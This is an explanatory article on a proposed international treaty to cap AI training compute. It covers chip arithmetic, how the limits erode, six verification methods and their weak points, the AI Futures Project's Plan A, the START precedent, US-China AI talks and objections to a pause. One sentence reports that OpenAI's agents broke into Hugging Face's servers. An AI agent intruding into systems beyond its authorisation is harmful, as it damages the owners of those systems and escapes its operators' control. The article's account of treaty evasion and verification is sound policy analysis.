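### How many chips does a forbidden model need?

Training compute equals the number of chips, times the operations each chip can do per second, times utilisation (the share of that speed the chips reach), times the length of the training run in seconds. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation it does 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). A developer aiming for 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would therefore need about 32,000 H100s.

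Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could own without registering, would take about five years to reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed. The table uses the assumptions behind the five-year estimate, along with Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard each cluster would be to find.

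| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years | Very difficult |
| 100 | 10 months | 79 years | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Easy |

A cluster of 1,000 chips might escape notice and could break the draft's limit in a month. But it would need eight years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and someone would probably have revealed it by then. The low limit is therefore hard to enforce exactly, but a violator would still be far from training a model at today's largest scale.

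### How the limits weaken

The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. If that continued, a model that takes 16 chips two years to train today would take them 81 days in two years' time and nine days in four. After a little over four years, a developer could get as much from 10²⁴ operations as from 10²⁶ now, so the treaty's ceiling would permit the kind of model it was meant to prevent. This is why the draft restricts research. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

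Training at many sites is another way around the limits. Reaching 10²⁴ operations in 90 days takes 320 H100s, which a developer could spread over 20 sites with 16 chips each, for about $10 million. If slow connections wasted half of the chips' time, the developer would need 40 sites and $20 million. This would still be illegal under the draft, which counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster. But an inspector visiting one site would find nothing over the limit. A run of 10²⁶ operations would be much harder to hide, because it would need at least 2,000 such sites and $1 billion worth of chips.

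The draft's most outdated assumption is that existing models can contribute little to AI research. That seemed true when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, so they concentrated on training and let people keep running existing models. A secret laboratory could now use a legal copy of an old model to do some of the research that the treaty forbids. Scher and colleagues had warned that if models became this capable, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them, which is harder and more intrusive than monitoring training.

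### Six ways to check

Governments would probably combine several verification methods, so that anyone cheating would have to evade all of them. The methods differ a lot in how soon they could be ready and in what they would reveal to a rival.

| Method | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from the factory | Could start soon; tracing old chips would take longer | Customers and production volumes |
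| Inspecting declared data centres | Days or weeks to locate the largest; much longer for small ones | Capacity, layout and military sites |
| Checks built into chips | Months for weak versions; 2–5 years for ones that could resist a capable state | Where sensitive chips are and what they run |
| Network monitoring | Ordinary meters exist; tamper-proof systems need work | Traffic patterns that hint at training methods |
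| Re-running samples of training | Needs a secure cluster that both sides trust | Model weights, code and data |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Already in use | The identity of spies and informants |

#### Counting chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine that those factories need. Inspectors could record every chip as it left the factory and follow it to a declared data centre, so they would notice if a government diverted new chips to a secret project.

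Investigators would have more trouble accounting for chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI's dataset of AI chip sales gives a rough total, but investigators would still have to trace individual chips through customer records. They could also miss chips made in China's own factories unless China lets inspectors in. Taiwan could avoid the diplomatic problem of signing a treaty alongside China by accepting inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for international nuclear inspections.

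#### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors compare a government's register with the chips in each building, and look for buildings missing from the register. Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check, since public information about these sites is often incomplete. In November 2025 the best-known public map of data centres covered only about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered. Intelligence agencies presumably know about many more data centres than the map shows.

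Inspectors could use much of the same equipment as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. A camera can show that nobody has moved a chip, but not what the chip is calculating.

#### Checks built into chips

A chip's reply to a message can help prove where the chip is. A server at a known place sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres from the server. Chips could also keep signed records of their work, which inspectors would compare with what the owner had declared.

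However, the owner has the chip in its own building, and a capable state could try to extract the key or refuse to install the software. Trust is also a problem. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip it sold to Chinese customers, after American legislators had proposed compulsory location tracking. China is unlikely to accept such a feature if only Americans understand how it works.

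#### Network monitoring

When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data to keep their copies of the model in sync. Chips that only run a finished model need to exchange much less. Inspectors could therefore put meters on the cables between groups of chips, or replace the cables with slower ones that would make ordinary training impractical.

This check works well for pretraining but less well for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that process attempting tasks, which looks like normal use. It would also miss new training methods that need less communication, so the draft bans research on them.

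#### Re-running samples

A developer declares what its chips did and saves copies of the model at regular points during training. Inspectors then pick a stretch of the training at random, repeat it on a cluster they trust, and see whether they get the same result. If the developer divides its declared work into 9,000 stretches and has lied in its declarations for 1% of them, inspectors who repeat 300 stretches have a 95% chance of finding at least one lie, using about 3% of the original computing power.

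Checking training by repeating part of it only works for declared chips. Inspectors also have to tolerate small calculation differences between machines, which leaves some room for cheating. The main obstacle is secrecy, because repeating the training requires the model's weights, code and data. A sealed facility that both countries had inspected could do the comparison and report only whether the results matched, but someone would have to build it first.

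#### Spies and whistleblowers

The best hope for finding a project that doesn't appear in any register is that someone who knows about it will reveal it. OpenAI listed 470 contributors to GPT-5, and many employees, relatives and suppliers might talk about a secret project of that size. The draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A small team working on a new kind of algorithm could still go unnoticed, and a whistleblower in China would take a much greater risk than one in California. A government that learns of a violation from a spy may be unable to prove it without exposing the spy.

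Governments are unlikely to sign an agreement they can't check, so Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that progress on verification methods can make a deal politically possible. They also argue that research done now would reduce the cost of verification and the risk of exposing secrets. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

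### Plan A

The AI Futures Project has a plan for a US slowdown, which would need an international agreement to last. In July, it published a longer scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree on a deal called Plan A and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, describes the proposal as basically an arms control deal. Both countries declare their computing power and pause new training, then resume together under shared rules.

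Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes how the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and put nearly all of them in data centres that both can audit. From the early 2030s, they would raise a common limit on capability together, at the same rate. They would stop in the mid-2030s, when models roughly match the best human experts, and use those models to work on alignment.

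| | The 2025 draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the halt | Perhaps decades | A short pause, then controlled progress to superintelligence in about 2040 |
| AI research | Ban on work that makes general-purpose AI more capable | Publish what happens in frontier training centres |
| Main limit | Training compute | A rising ceiling on capability |
| If the deal collapses | Sanctions, then action against a violator's chips | Each side can destroy the other's newer computing power |

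The plan's protection against cheating depends on finding 98.5% of all chips. If a country had two million H100s, the remaining 1.5% would be 30,000 hidden chips, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in just over three months. AI Futures nevertheless calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because researchers also need computing power for experiments and for many generations of models. But the estimate is sensitive to better algorithms, which would also help a hidden project.

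Publishing research would let everyone see whether the official projects were following the rules and let safety researchers learn from one another, but it would also help the secret project, which could read the same papers. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted researchers to face penalties for sharing new methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter measures if governments had the will. The scenario also includes a tougher alternative, Plan S, meant to gain more than 25 years.

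The monitoring equipment for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. Astral Codex Ten says its author has recommended grants to organisations building the equipment.

### How long would a deal take?

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, is a discouraging precedent. American and Soviet negotiators began talks in 1982 and took nine years, with interruptions, to reach an agreement. The treaty came into force only in December 1994, partly because the Soviet Union had collapsed in the meantime. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, and the parties had seven years to finish their cuts.

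START I limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers, which inspectors could count. AI chips are far more numerous and easier to move, and the technology changes faster. If the computing power needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall almost 20,000-fold over nine years of talks, and any limits from the first year would be useless by the end.

A crisis might produce an agreement much sooner. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, and President Kennedy made the main decisions with about 15 advisers. A president who became convinced that AI was slipping out of control would not wait years for experts to define a training run. Within a few weeks, the United States and China might agree to restrict the few data centres large enough for the most dangerous work, and check compliance using satellites, spies and visiting inspectors. The deal might last about three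 months, while both governments spent heavily on better verification and negotiated a longer-lasting agreement.

This seems more realistic than a treaty on the scale of START, since neither government is likely to accept strict limits before it is frightened. But three months is shorter than the 120 days countries would have to register their chips under the draft treaty, and far shorter than the time needed to build secure checks into chips. The two sides would have to renew the temporary deal several times while they still couldn't see smaller clusters. They would also have to decide technical matters that few officials understand, under great pressure. Even an unsigned draft treaty could help then, because negotiators could take definitions and inspection rules from it.

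### Where the United States and China stand

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and promised to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline and quotes both official texts. The texts are almost identical except for the name of the talks. The White House called them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

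Neither text limits what anyone may build. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating. An incident channel could still be valuable. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack unless someone quickly told them otherwise.

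On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The governments also plan to exchange good practice in testing. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December, neither government seems to have announced any result from the November round.

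Chinese officials have been cautious but positive. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Xi said AI must develop under human control, and that his tone was more measured than that of Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the danger. Before the summit, economic officials discussed early warnings at a meeting in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the wider consultations candid, in-depth and constructive. This is standard diplomatic language and doesn't show that Beijing would accept inspectors in its data centres.

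Some Chinese researchers have gone further. Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan co-wrote a 2024 article in Science with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted governments to be ready to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems if worrying abilities appeared. Yao has won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Xue has advised the Chinese government on AI governance, but they were writing as scholars and could not commit the state.

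### The case against a pause

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues convincingly that tracking every AI chip would not require a surveillance state, despite the objections of many Plan A readers. Hardly anyone owns half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, and governments already track other dangerous goods. The draft treaty's research restrictions are a more serious intrusion, because they would let officials question scientists about their ideas and punish them for publishing. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development could leave superintelligence under the control of between one and ten people, which would be a worse threat to freedom. This argument is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is close and would obey its owners.

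If the agreement collapsed, chips stockpiled during the pause could make the next race more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that how much more dangerous depends on the risk without a pause. If an uncontrolled race would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. But if the risk was only 10% because a chip shortage would have kept progress slow, a collapse after years of stockpiling could raise it sharply. The agreement could well collapse. START and its successor, New START, lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran about two years after it took effect.

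Plan A's remedy is to let each country destroy the other's newer chips if the deal breaks down. In Forethought's description, the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes these as kill switches controlled by the rival. They would remove much of the incentive to break the deal, but a false alarm could shut down AI services that hospitals and banks depend on. Congress seems unlikely to agree to this. Limiting chip production, which the draft treaty allows, would be a simpler way to keep the stockpile small, although it would also restrict the use of existing models.

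The strongest objection, which Friedman makes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that a shared danger doesn't settle who keeps the lead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American research and time to catch up, but those are the concessions the United States is least likely to make. If the deal instead preserved the American lead, China would see it as containment. Better verification can't solve this, because each side could confirm that the other was complying and still not know whether the deal was worth having.

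AI Futures argues that an enforced tie would suit China because it is behind and afraid of losing the race, and that the United States would accept a tie to avoid a catastrophe. In a reply to the critique *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of the plan conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but added that the United States would then have more. That is true, but a deal requires both governments to be willing to sign at the same time. This is most likely when both fear an uncontrolled AI more than they fear each other, but in late 2026 Trump was still saying that he opposed any robust regulation.
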